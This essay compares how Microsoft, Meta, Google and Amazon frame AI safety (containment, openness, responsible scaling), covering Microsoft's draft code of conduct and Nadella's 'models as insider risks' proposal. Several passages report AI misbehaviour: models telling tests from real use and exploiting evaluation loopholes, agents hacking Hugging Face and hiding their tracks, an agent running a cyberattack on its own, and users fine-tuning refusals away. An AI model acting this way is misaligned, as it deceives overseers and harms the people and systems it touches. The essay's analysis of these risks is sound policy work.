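# Convergence of Big Tech AI safety doctrines in the race to superintelligence

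## The companies, the three doctrines and the test of convergence

Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Each company has a safety doctrine, a stated view of where the danger from advanced AI lies and what keeps it acceptable. These doctrines were very different at first. Microsoft's AI division spoke of containing AI, Meta spoke of publishing it for anyone to use, and Google and Amazon spoke of adding safeguards as their models became more capable. But the four companies' published documents on severe AI risks now look much alike, as do the systems they are building.

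The similarity between the companies' rules is puzzling, because people who disagree about what makes a machine dangerous should write different rules for it. The companies may have come to agree, or they may only have adopted the same terms or document format while each continues to do what it would have done anyway. A company can easily copy a rival's vocabulary, so similar wording is weak evidence of agreement.

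### The doctrines and their basic terms

Containment is the doctrine that people must keep AI limited and under their control, whatever its aims. The doctrine's chief advocate among the four companies is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about humans not to harm them).

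Openness is the doctrine that publishing model weights makes AI safer and spreads its benefits and power. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download a model with open weights, run it on their own hardware and modify it. Meta was for years the best-known American advocate of this approach. Herrera notes in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (2026) that open models have a reputation for being less secure, and closed models for costing more and allowing less customization.

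Responsible scaling is the doctrine that safeguards must increase in step with measured dangerous capabilities. Google and Amazon each adopted a version of it. Under this doctrine, test results should determine whether a model is open or closed, broad or narrow.

A company could consistently follow both containment and responsible scaling by limiting its systems and testing them at every step. Openness is harder to combine with either doctrine, because a company cannot recall model weights once it releases them, and users can remove its built-in safeguards. If a company with an openness doctrine also commits to making safeguards keep pace with capabilities, it will eventually have to compromise on either the doctrine or the commitment.

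The documents that look alike are safety frameworks, in which companies publish how they test for and manage severe risks from frontier models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the four companies promised to write them. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk management was still voluntary when the report came out in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law.

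Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must take a specified step before it continues. For biological weapons, the worry is uplift, the help a model gives someone trying to cause harm beyond what they could get without it. A company might set its threshold at a model that lets a novice do what previously took a trained biologist. It could then give novices a hard planning task, some with the model and some without, and compare the results.

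Something close to this happened in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Under a framework that required proof of danger, the companies could have released the same models without those safeguards, because the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous. Small differences in how a company words a threshold can therefore determine what it has to do.

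Companies also rely on tests to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and these tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore cross a threshold without the company knowing.

### The race since 2025

Meta was the first of the four companies to put superintelligence in the name of a department. It rebranded its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, as Goldman and Kahn report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). Meta also invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and made its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. According to eMarketer's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures*, Meta soon divided the new organization into four units,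 for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure, and reportedly scrapped its frontier model Llama 4 Behemoth after disappointing early tests. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Meta kept it closed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

Microsoft could not have made the same move in June 2025. Its contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and its partner since 2019, barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. AGI is, roughly, AI as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. The contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured by computing power. Suleyman, who joined the company in March 2024, told Goldman and Kahn that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence"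 push* reports that Microsoft meanwhile developed smaller language models and algorithms for images and voice.

The two companies replaced these terms on October 28, 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that the new agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Compute thresholds would still apply to its models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI existed, though Microsoft described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. Under the agreement, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement would last until the panel confirmed AGI.

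Nine days later, on November 6, Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, with himself as leader and Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. He told Axios that the team would take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on April 27, 2026. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now obtain one too. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft (2026) states that these payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. A finding that AGI had arrived would therefore no longer end them. The announcement does not address the compute thresholds in the October agreement.

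Google needed less reorganization because its laboratory, Google DeepMind, had been working toward AGI long before 2025. In August 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, appointed the laboratory's co-founder Demis Hassabis as Chief Scientist to intensify its focus on AGI, according to Rediff's *Alphabet Realigns AI Leadership To Accelerate AGI Development* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the development of Gemini, Google's family of models. A month later the laboratory opened a DeepMind Institute to work on what comes after AGI, including safety and how to give everyone a stake in the growth AI brings. Google DeepMind said it did so because AGI is close, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

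Amazon's path was the least direct. It founded an AGI Lab in San Francisco in December 2024, built around several dozen people from the startup Adept. A year later, in a memo that Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy put AI models, chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis. Jassy also put Pieter Abbeel, a specialist in robotics and reinforcement learning, in charge of the team that builds the base model. By June 2026 DeSantis was conceding that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding workloads, though he hoped to change that within a year (Stan, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In July Amazon cut jobs across its AGI organization and confirmed to GeekWire that it was closing the San Francisco site, though Abbeel's research on frontier models would continue.

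Later that month Business Insider reported that Amazon was cutting back most of Nova, its main in-house model family, to concentrate on one new frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, presented this as part of a retreat that had begun with layoffs and office closures. That reading needs some qualification because the story came partly from Amazon's official schedule and partly from its employees. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) separates the two. Amazon's cloud business had set end dates in September 2026 for Nova Premier, Nova Canvas and Nova Reel. Nova 2 Omni had no official end date, only employees' account that Amazon was maintaining it with less investment. Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic and two related services reportedly stayed in development.

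Abbeel's group released the new model, Ergo, with open weights on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) calls it a frontier model, but whether it is one depends on which models it is compared with. By Amazon's own figures, Ergo ranks first among American open-weights models on all seven coding benchmarks in the announcement. On an internal software engineering test it scored 65.4, ahead of the Chinese open-weights model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6 but well behind Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 at 85.3. The gap with Anthropic is wider on very long tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. This gap matters for safety because a framework written for frontier models has little effect on a company whose models stay behind the frontier. Amazon also profits from other companies' work at the frontier. By Stan's account it is investing $33 billion in Anthropic, and it sells access to other companies'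 models through its cloud.

Amazon says it opened Ergo's weights because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Someone could accept this commercial case while thinking that openness does nothing for safety, so releasing Ergo doesn't necessarily mean Amazon has adopted Meta's old doctrine.

### What each company says it is building

Of the four companies, only Meta and Microsoft have plainly stated that superintelligence is their goal, and they mean different things by the term. Reporters nonetheless often describe all four as racing to it.

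In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg writes that developing superintelligence "is now in sight" and that Meta wants to bring a personal one to everyone. He does not define superintelligence, but he describes a helper that knows its user deeply, sees and hears what the user sees and hears through devices such as glasses, and helps the user pursue goals they choose.

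Suleyman defines superintelligence as going far beyond AGI, which he writes is often seen as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. But he says Microsoft is building "humanist superintelligence", systems that tend to stay within particular domains and have limited autonomy. A program that outdid every doctor at diagnosis and could do nothing else would fit this description, though it would not be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense of AI that far exceeds human ability across many fields. So Microsoft does say that it pursues superintelligence, but it uses the word in a narrower sense.

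Google's leaders speak of AGI. Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected it in two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in the year. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). It seems safer to attribute this human-level goal to Google than to attribute superintelligence to it, because AGI is the goal Hassabis named. He also wants to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else, which could be read as superintelligence under another name. Axios counts Google among the companies with ambitions like Microsoft's, but that grouping is the reporter's.

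Amazon's stated aims are more modest still. It had a group called AGI, which it told job applicants was working on Nova models and on useful agents that act in the digital and physical worlds. Part of the group's purpose was to power the voice assistant Alexa, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Jassy seemed to distance himself from the label in his memo, where he wrote of "the team we've called 'AGI'", and he did not mention superintelligence. DeSantis wants Amazon to build one of the "most capable intelligent models out there", according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*. Amazon therefore aims to compete with the leading models but has not committed itself, in these statements, to building something beyond human ability.

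The labels matter for comparing doctrines because a company writes its safety promises about what it says it is building. Whether they also reflect different research is open to dispute. Goldman and Kahn thought in November 2025 that superintelligence was for now "better marketing than science", and if they were right, researchers at Meta and Google may be doing much the same work under different names.

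### Four levels of likeness

Convergence here means that the companies' rules are becoming alike. That can happen at four levels, each harder to reach than the one before.

1. Vocabulary. The companies use the same terms, such as "frontier", "severe risk" or "human control".
2. Document structure. Their frameworks have the same parts: a list of dangers, a way of testing for them, thresholds, safeguards, and someone who signs off.
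3. Thresholds with required actions. Given the same model and the same test results, the frameworks would oblige the companies to do the same thing. Frameworks with identical structures can fail here. One company may judge a model by what it can do before any safeguards, and another by its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The same model might then set off a halt at one company and go on sale at the other.
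4. Conduct. The companies in fact release, delay or withhold models in similar circumstances.

Conduct is the strongest evidence of the four, but it is easy to misread. Until October 2025, a contract with OpenAI required Microsoft to keep its own models below a certain size. A company that believed in containment might have chosen the same limit. Restraint is evidence of a doctrine only if it comes from the doctrine, or at least continues once the other reasons for it have gone.

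In a letter and an essay published about three months apart, Zuckerberg and Suleyman both write that superintelligence is approaching, that it should empower people rather than replace them, and that it brings new dangers. Despite this shared vocabulary, they differ on what a company should do about the dangers. Zuckerberg promises rigor in reducing the risks, and the only specific decision he singles out for care is what Meta chooses to open source. Suleyman wants to limit the range of tasks the systems perform and how far they may act alone. Neither sets a threshold, so each company is left to judge how much care or limitation is enough.

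Suppose a company builds an assistant that manages every part of its user's life and acts for days without asking permission, and the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Zuckerberg's caution about open source does not apply, and the assistant is close to the product he hopes to sell. Suleyman would object to it however well the company guards the weights, because it has a great deal of autonomy and no particular domain. He too wants an AI companion for everyone, so he would object to how freely this one acts. Now suppose the company instead has a system that diagnoses illness better than any doctor, does nothing else, and leaves every decision to a physician. Suleyman presents medical systems of this kind as the safer sort of superintelligence, and his essay contains no rule about publishing weights. Under Zuckerberg's letter, the decision that would require caution from Meta is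 whether to publish the weights.

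## Microsoft's containment doctrine

Mustafa Suleyman argued for containment before he joined Microsoft, in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology that he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. *The Coming Wave* defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. This includes technical safety research, audits, control of scarce inputs such as advanced chips, national laws and treaties.

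In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman concludes that containment looks close to impossible but that people have to achieve it anyway. Useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread, and people have then used them in ways their inventors did not foresee. The closest exception is nuclear weapons, which governments have only partly contained, helped by the cost and difficulty of building them. Software is far easier to copy. Suleyman also thinks that rivalry between states, the prospect of profit, researchers' habit of publishing and ego all push AI forward, so one company or government cannot stop it by holding back.

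### Why containment would have no end

In his November 2025 essay for Microsoft, Suleyman applies this worry to superintelligence. He expects such a system to have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, and so to keep improving after its makers have finished building it. Ordinary safety testing does not suit a system like this, because a test shows how one version behaves and the system would soon change. Its developers would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity".

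A simple calculation, which is not Suleyman's, shows how demanding this is. Suppose each new version independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping control. The chance that the first 100 versions all stay under control is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If better safeguards cut the risk to 0.1 percent per version, the chance rises to about 90 percent, but it falls back to 37 percent after 1,000 versions. So if new versions keep coming, the safeguards have to keep improving, and quickly enough that the risks from all future versions add up to something small.

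The number of developers matters in the same way, because one laboratory's escaped system could do worldwide harm even if every other laboratory was careful. Suleyman therefore says that every commercial lab, startup and government would have to work on containment and alignment all the time, and that someone would still have to deal with "the bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers". He adds that nobody he has met in AI development, safety research or policy has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety.

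Suleyman proposes building a superintelligence that needs less containment, rather than building none at all. His "humanist superintelligence" would start from particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. He thinks a series of such systems would pose less severe containment and alignment problems than one system that outperforms people at everything.

Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. He reports that it solved 85 percent of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as a challenge to its readers, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at most and ordered many more expensive tests. If similar results are possible in many other fields, people could have most of what they want from superintelligence without the dangers he fears. He wants such systems to serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier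 safety and alignment research". The most attractive feature of his proposal is that it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first.

The proposal deals less well with competition. If limits make a system less capable, a company that ignores them can pull ahead, and Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments will have to coordinate to overcome, so Microsoft cannot achieve the safety he describes by limiting only its own systems.

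People who want AI to advance as fast as possible also object to containment. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) cites a manifesto in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Suleyman calls himself an accelerationist too, but he told Albergotti that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission". He said developers will have to give up some capability to keep people in control, which he called a very tough trade-off. In his essay he is more optimistic, promising almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks. Whether he is right depends on how many of the benefits need a general system, which nobody has measured.

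### Three restrictions and a pledge to stop

In interviews, Suleyman has said he would withhold three abilities from an AI system, namely full autonomy, self-improvement and setting its own goals. Each ability removes a different check. A system without full autonomy has to ask a person for permission. If it cannot improve itself, its developers' latest test results still apply, and if it cannot set its own goals, they at least know what it is trying to do. A system with all three abilities could change into something its developers had never tested and pursue a goal they had never given it. Suleyman is less specific in his November 2025 essay, where he promises "real restrictions on autonomy" and treats self-improvement as the reason containment would have to be permanent.

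All three come in degrees, which makes the restrictions harder to apply than they sound. An agent that works overnight on a programming task has some autonomy. If the task is to improve the software that trains Microsoft's next model, the agent also contributes to the improvement of AI, though engineers still decide whether to use its work. If it breaks the task into steps, it sets small goals of its own. Suleyman plainly does not mean to ban all of this, since Microsoft sells coding agents. But until the restrictions define how much is allowed, no one can tell whether a system has broken them.

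Suleyman also holds that control must come before alignment. In a post on X in January 2026, he wrote that people cannot steer something they cannot control, and that alignment without containment amounts to asking nicely. The argument rests on the idea that containment works whatever a system is disposed to do, so a developer needs to know only what the system is able to do. Relying on alignment requires knowing how the system is disposed to act, including in situations that no test has covered.

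Containment becomes less reliable as systems become more capable, though. A system much more capable than the people guarding it might find flaws in its containment that they had missed, or persuade one of them to release it. Safety would then depend again on alignment, meaning what the system is disposed to do. Suleyman raises this problem in his essay when he asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, but he offers no answer. His argument for putting control first is therefore best suited to systems that are not much more capable than their guards. This may be why he also wants to limit what Microsoft builds.

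In December 2025 Suleyman went further, telling Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that had the potential to run away from people. Few heads of AI laboratories have said anything so definite, but the scope of the pledge depends on what "potential" means. Read strictly, the word covers any system that could improve itself, because Suleyman says that nobody knows how to guarantee such a system's safety. The pledge would then forbid most of what people usually mean by superintelligence. A looser reading would let Microsoft continue until it saw signs that a system was escaping, which might be too late. Suleyman did not attach a test to the pledge, and Microsoft's thresholds are in a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework.

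It is also hard to tell how much of the doctrine comes from fear of losing control. Albergotti believes Suleyman's concern is genuine, since he held it long before ChatGPT, but notes that it also suits Microsoft's business. The company sells mostly to other businesses, which would be content with AI of average intelligence if it were extremely reliable, and unpredictable models have slowed their adoption of AI. A company that cared only about sales might therefore want controllable AI too. The two motives would conflict over a system that was reliable enough to sell but still dangerous to build.

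### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published draft rules for the behavior of its own MAI models. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. Microsoft worked on it for five to six months (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). In July, before it came out, about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and had at times tried to cover their tracks. Suleyman called this "a warning shot".

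The draft ranks the instructions a model receives in three tiers, according to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026). The code comes first, the operator's policies second and the user's preferences third. An operator is an organization or person that builds a product on Microsoft's models. If a hospital deploys a model and forbids it to suggest drug doses, the model should not suggest one even if a doctor asks. If the hospital tells the model to hide its actions from auditors, the model should refuse, because the code forbids this and ranks above the hospital's policies.

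According to Hennis, the rules on human control forbid models to resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, or to obscure the record of their actions. A model working autonomously has an agreed stopping condition, and once it meets that condition, it may not continue or restart until someone authorizes it again. It should have no more access to a computer system than it needs. Web pages, files, the output of software tools and messages from other AI systems have no authority over it by default. This last rule defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read.

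Another rule requires a model to fail a task that it cannot finish without breaking the code. BNN Bloomberg explains that the rule is meant to address the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to accomplish what someone has asked of it. For example, an agent repairing a database might need a password nobody has given it. Under the draft, it should report that it could not do the repair rather than look for the password in an engineer's files. The rule applies where success would "meaningfully" violate the code, so in practice the model has to decide which violations are meaningful.

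*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft also prohibits models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, producing violent or sexually explicit content, or carrying out offensive cyber operations. These more familiar prohibitions concern misuse by people, and a company could adopt them without holding any view on containment. Suleyman's doctrine appears instead in the rules on shutdown, stopping conditions and failure.

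Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks. Suleyman said some questions were still open, including how a model should deal with someone in a sensitive state. Woollacott reports that the company was not using the code to train its models when it published the draft, and that it planned to release a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The revision does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Models that Microsoft was selling that autumn were therefore trained without the code. Hennis notes that the draft's conclusion describes the code as a north star and not a guarantee of how models perform today. Hennis advises organizations that buy Microsoft's models to treat it "as evidence, not as a control".

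The draft code also has a narrow scope. It covers MAI models wherever an operator deploys them but, by Hennis's reading of its glossary, not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models, so the code could apply to the model behind one feature of a Microsoft product but not to the model behind another.

### Models as powerful insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay on X whose argument does cover other companies' models. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) starts from the premise that engineers could trace a traditional program's faults to particular parts of its code, but cannot trace a model's behavior to particular training data or weights. Yet, he writes, companies give models their most sensitive data and let them take critical actions. Nadella calls these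 present-day systems "Super Intelligence", using the term much more loosely than Suleyman, for whom superintelligence is still to come.

Nadella proposes to treat a model as an insider risk, security staff's term for the danger from people who already have access to an organization's systems. A company may require a second signature on large payments even if it trusts its accountant, because the accountant might make a mistake or someone might steal their password. Companies have managed insiders for decades by giving each one an identity, limiting what they can access and recording what they do. Nadella wants the same precautions for models, whether their weights are open or closed, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

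Nadella insists that these controls "must sit outside the model", because neither reading a model's reasoning nor having models check each other is enough. He regards a readable chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, as non-negotiable, but says nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself consistently faithful. He also recommends having models check each other, though this can leave a company with one opaque model monitoring another. He relies on a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. For example, if an agent pays invoices, the payment system should reject anything above a set sum, however good the agent's reasons are.

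Nadella set out seven rules for companies, including one that calls for an emergency brake so that an authorized person can stop a model mid-task. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, quotes the motto "Trust the model the least". Nadella also asked for tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures, according to Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November and said every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Microsoft sells software that manages identities and permissions, so this advice also benefits its business.

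The comparison with employees is useful, but models differ from employees in ways that weaken it. Companies rely on most of their staff being honest and on two people seldom having the same fault at once, which is why a second signature helps. A thousand copies of one model may all have the same fault, and a message that misleads one copy may mislead the rest. Employees also fear dismissal and prison. Controls designed for people would have to be stricter and work faster to give the same protection with models.

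Insider controls also do not protect an organization from models it has not let in. Shortly before Nadella spoke in Sydney, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described what Neely calls the first known cyberattack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Without human direction, the agent read security patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed and broke into a server. The server's owner could have followed all of Nadella's advice about its own agents and still been attacked. Suleyman's demand that everyone take part in containment is meant for such cases, and a single company's security rules cannot meet it.

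### Do Microsoft's models stay within a domain?

The page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* lists the company's five latest models. Three of them, which transcribe speech, generate images or produce a voice, fit the doctrine easily. The other two fit less clearly. Microsoft describes MAI-Thinking-1 as built for "the complex problems that matter most" and advertises its reasoning and its results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a lightweight coding model that can act as an agent inside Microsoft's programming tools GitHub Copilot and VS Code.

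A domain makes a system safer only if it limits what the system can affect. A reasoning model for complex problems has no evident domain. Coding looks more like one, since it has its own subject matter and programmers can check the results, but it doesn't set such a limit, because code runs hospitals, banks and power stations. Suleyman made much the same point in September 2026, when he said that anyone who can write code can create all kinds of applications and systems, and that models can now write flawless code and breach systems (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). AI is itself software, so a coding model is also the kind of narrow system most likely to help with self-improvement, one of the three things Suleyman would withhold.

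Even the medical example is less narrow than it looks. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), a Microsoft paper, describes MAI-DxO as an orchestrator, a program that has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. MAI-DxO got its best results with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Limiting a product to one domain restrains its users, but anyone with access to the underlying model can use it for something else. The companion that Suleyman wants to offer everyone can hardly stay within one domain, because it would help users learn, work and get things done.

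Microsoft can partly defend itself by pointing out that Suleyman wrote only that his systems "tend towards the domain specific", which a general model does not strictly contradict. But an engineer cannot use a tendency to decide which model not to build. A better defense is that the limits are for systems near superintelligence, and MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash are nowhere near it. This is reasonable for now, though it would be more convincing if Microsoft had said how capable a general model may become before the company has to narrow it.

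The draft code suggests that Microsoft is moving to limits that apply whatever subject a model works on. These are rules on stopping conditions, access and renewed authorization, and an agent could be good at everything and still comply with them. They are easier to reconcile with the products Microsoft sells, but they make the safety of a general model depend on the rules working. They also give up the main advantage of a narrow system, which is that it lacks the abilities it would need to do serious harm outside its subject.

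### Is the code containment or alignment?

The code is hard to classify under Suleyman's distinction between containing a system and aligning it. It concerns control, but Microsoft intends to implement it through training, which changes what a model is disposed to do. Researchers call the disposition to accept correction and shutdown corrigibility, and they usually treat it as a form of alignment or a partial substitute for it. By Suleyman's own argument of January 2026, relying only on training to make a model stop amounts to asking it nicely.

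Suppose two companies each run an agent that has to stop work at six o'clock. The first relies on training, so its agent stops because it has learned to respect stopping conditions. The second also sets its agent's passwords to expire at six. On most days the two arrangements look the same. But if the training fails in a situation that no test covered, the first agent keeps working, while the second is locked out. A capable agent might still find another way in, and then only its training would hold it back.

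Some of the code's rules can take either form. Operators can enforce stopping conditions and access limits from outside, and when they do, the rules are containment in Nadella's sense. The rule that a model should fail a task rather than violate the code depends on the model, which has to recognize the violation and then choose to fail. The ban on hiding information from auditors also depends on the model, and it matters most when auditors don't know what to look for. Tests of these rules will also be less informative if models can tell when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues found that they increasingly can.

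Microsoft seems to want both containment and alignment. Its draft AI code of conduct treats "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligence as a single challenge, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). According to Hennis, the draft states that the code does not replace other safety processes. Nadella proposes setting "the hard problem of alignment" aside for now and beginning with containment. These positions are compatible. External controls and training tend to fail for different reasons, so a company that uses both is safer than one that relies on either alone.

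Combining them makes Microsoft's doctrine less distinctive. Anthropic, which is not known for a doctrine of containment, wrote a constitution for its Claude models years earlier, and Microsoft now plans to shape its own models similarly. The two documents differ on what a model is. Anthropic's says the company is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status, while Microsoft's says its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, as BNN Bloomberg reports. This difference affects how each company can justify its rules on shutdown. If a model might have interests, people who shut it down have those interests to weigh against their own safety, even if safety takes priority, whereas Microsoft's draft recognizes no such interests.

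## Meta's openness doctrine and the closing of its best models

Microsoft's controls leave a model in the hands of whoever runs it, which Mark Zuckerberg long considered dangerous in itself. In July 2024 he proposed open-source AI as the alternative in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Meta published with Llama 3.1, then its largest open-weights model. Two years later Meta was keeping its strongest models closed, though Zuckerberg still argued that spreading AI widely was the way to make it safe.

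### The case for openness in 2024

Much of Zuckerberg's 2024 case for open source concerned power. He wrote that it would give more people access to AI and ensure that "power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A company that alone holds a model's weights can raise the price, change what the model will discuss or withdraw it, and its customers have to accept this. Zuckerberg wrote partly from experience, since he felt that Apple's rules for its devices had limited what Meta could build. He also pointed out that Meta didn't make its money selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little.

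He also expected openness to reduce accidents. A company that hosts a model decides who may test it and how closely, but anyone with the weights can run whatever tests they like and publish the results without permission. This gives outsiders a better chance of finding flaws the developer missed. Supporters compare this to open-source software, where outsiders find bugs and everyone benefits from the fix. But programmers can read source code, whereas nobody can yet read a model's weights and see what it will do. A fix also reaches only the users who want it, because anyone can keep the old version.

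Zuckerberg argued that defenders can keep deliberate misuse in check if everyone has similar models. Governments and large institutions have far more computing power than a lone attacker, so they can get more out of those models.

Even then his support for openness was conditional. According to Fortune, he said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to open a model after a significant change in what AI could do. He did not say how large a change he meant.

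### A release that nobody can undo

The main objection to openness is that a release is permanent and users can remove the safeguards. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and a user with the weights can train it further on examples of such requests with answers until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than building the model did. A developer who later discovers a dangerous ability can warn people, but cannot change the copies already downloaded.

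Zuckerberg gave his fullest reply in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same is true of hacking. One person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems. His example is the Hugging Face attack, which Suleyman had called a warning shot. Zuckerberg drew the opposite lesson because Hugging Face had relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities.

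The comparison with lawyers works because a trial gives both sides the same case, a judge and time to prepare. Computer security is a little like this, since defenders can look for flaws with the same tools as attackers, although many organizations are slow to install fixes. Biology is much less like a trial, because even if everyone had a superintelligent biologist, they would still be vulnerable to a new virus while they waited for someone to test and manufacture a vaccine.

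Zuckerberg treats biology differently. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He wants governments to control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy".

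His historical point has some merit. If few people want to make such weapons, helping everyone with the science may do less damage than it seems. But few attacks could also mean that the people with the motive have mostly lacked the skill, which a capable model might supply. The plan to adjust later is even weaker. Waiting for evidence is sensible with a hosted model, which the company can change or switch off. With open weights, Meta could close its next model after an attack, but the model that had helped the attacker would remain in circulation.

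His proposal to give governments early copies of new models fits openness better. Defenders could use the months before a release to find and repair flaws in critical systems. With open weights, delay can help only during this period, since anyone can download the model afterwards.

Some critics object to Zuckerberg's treatment of safety as a question of who has power. Platformer finds it worrisome because developers may fail to control the systems at all. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path would end in "human replacement and disempowerment", and called for a pause in advanced AI development. Zuckerberg answers that many agents with different owners would check one another, as competitors do in an economy. This assumes that each agent keeps acting in its owner's interests. If the agents share a fault, giving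 one to everyone would also spread that fault.

The essay also differs from Microsoft's draft code, which ranks the user last, on whom a model should obey. Zuckerberg wants agents to share the user's goals rather than Meta's, within legal and safety boundaries. Open weights give users even more control, because users can also remove those boundaries.

### From Llama to Muse

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year (quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmark questions, which would have inflated its scores. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) write in *Meta Superintelligence* that the real wake-up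 call was Meta's loss of its lead in open-weights models to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) trace the rebuilding of Meta's entire AI organization to Llama 4's "disastrous" release.

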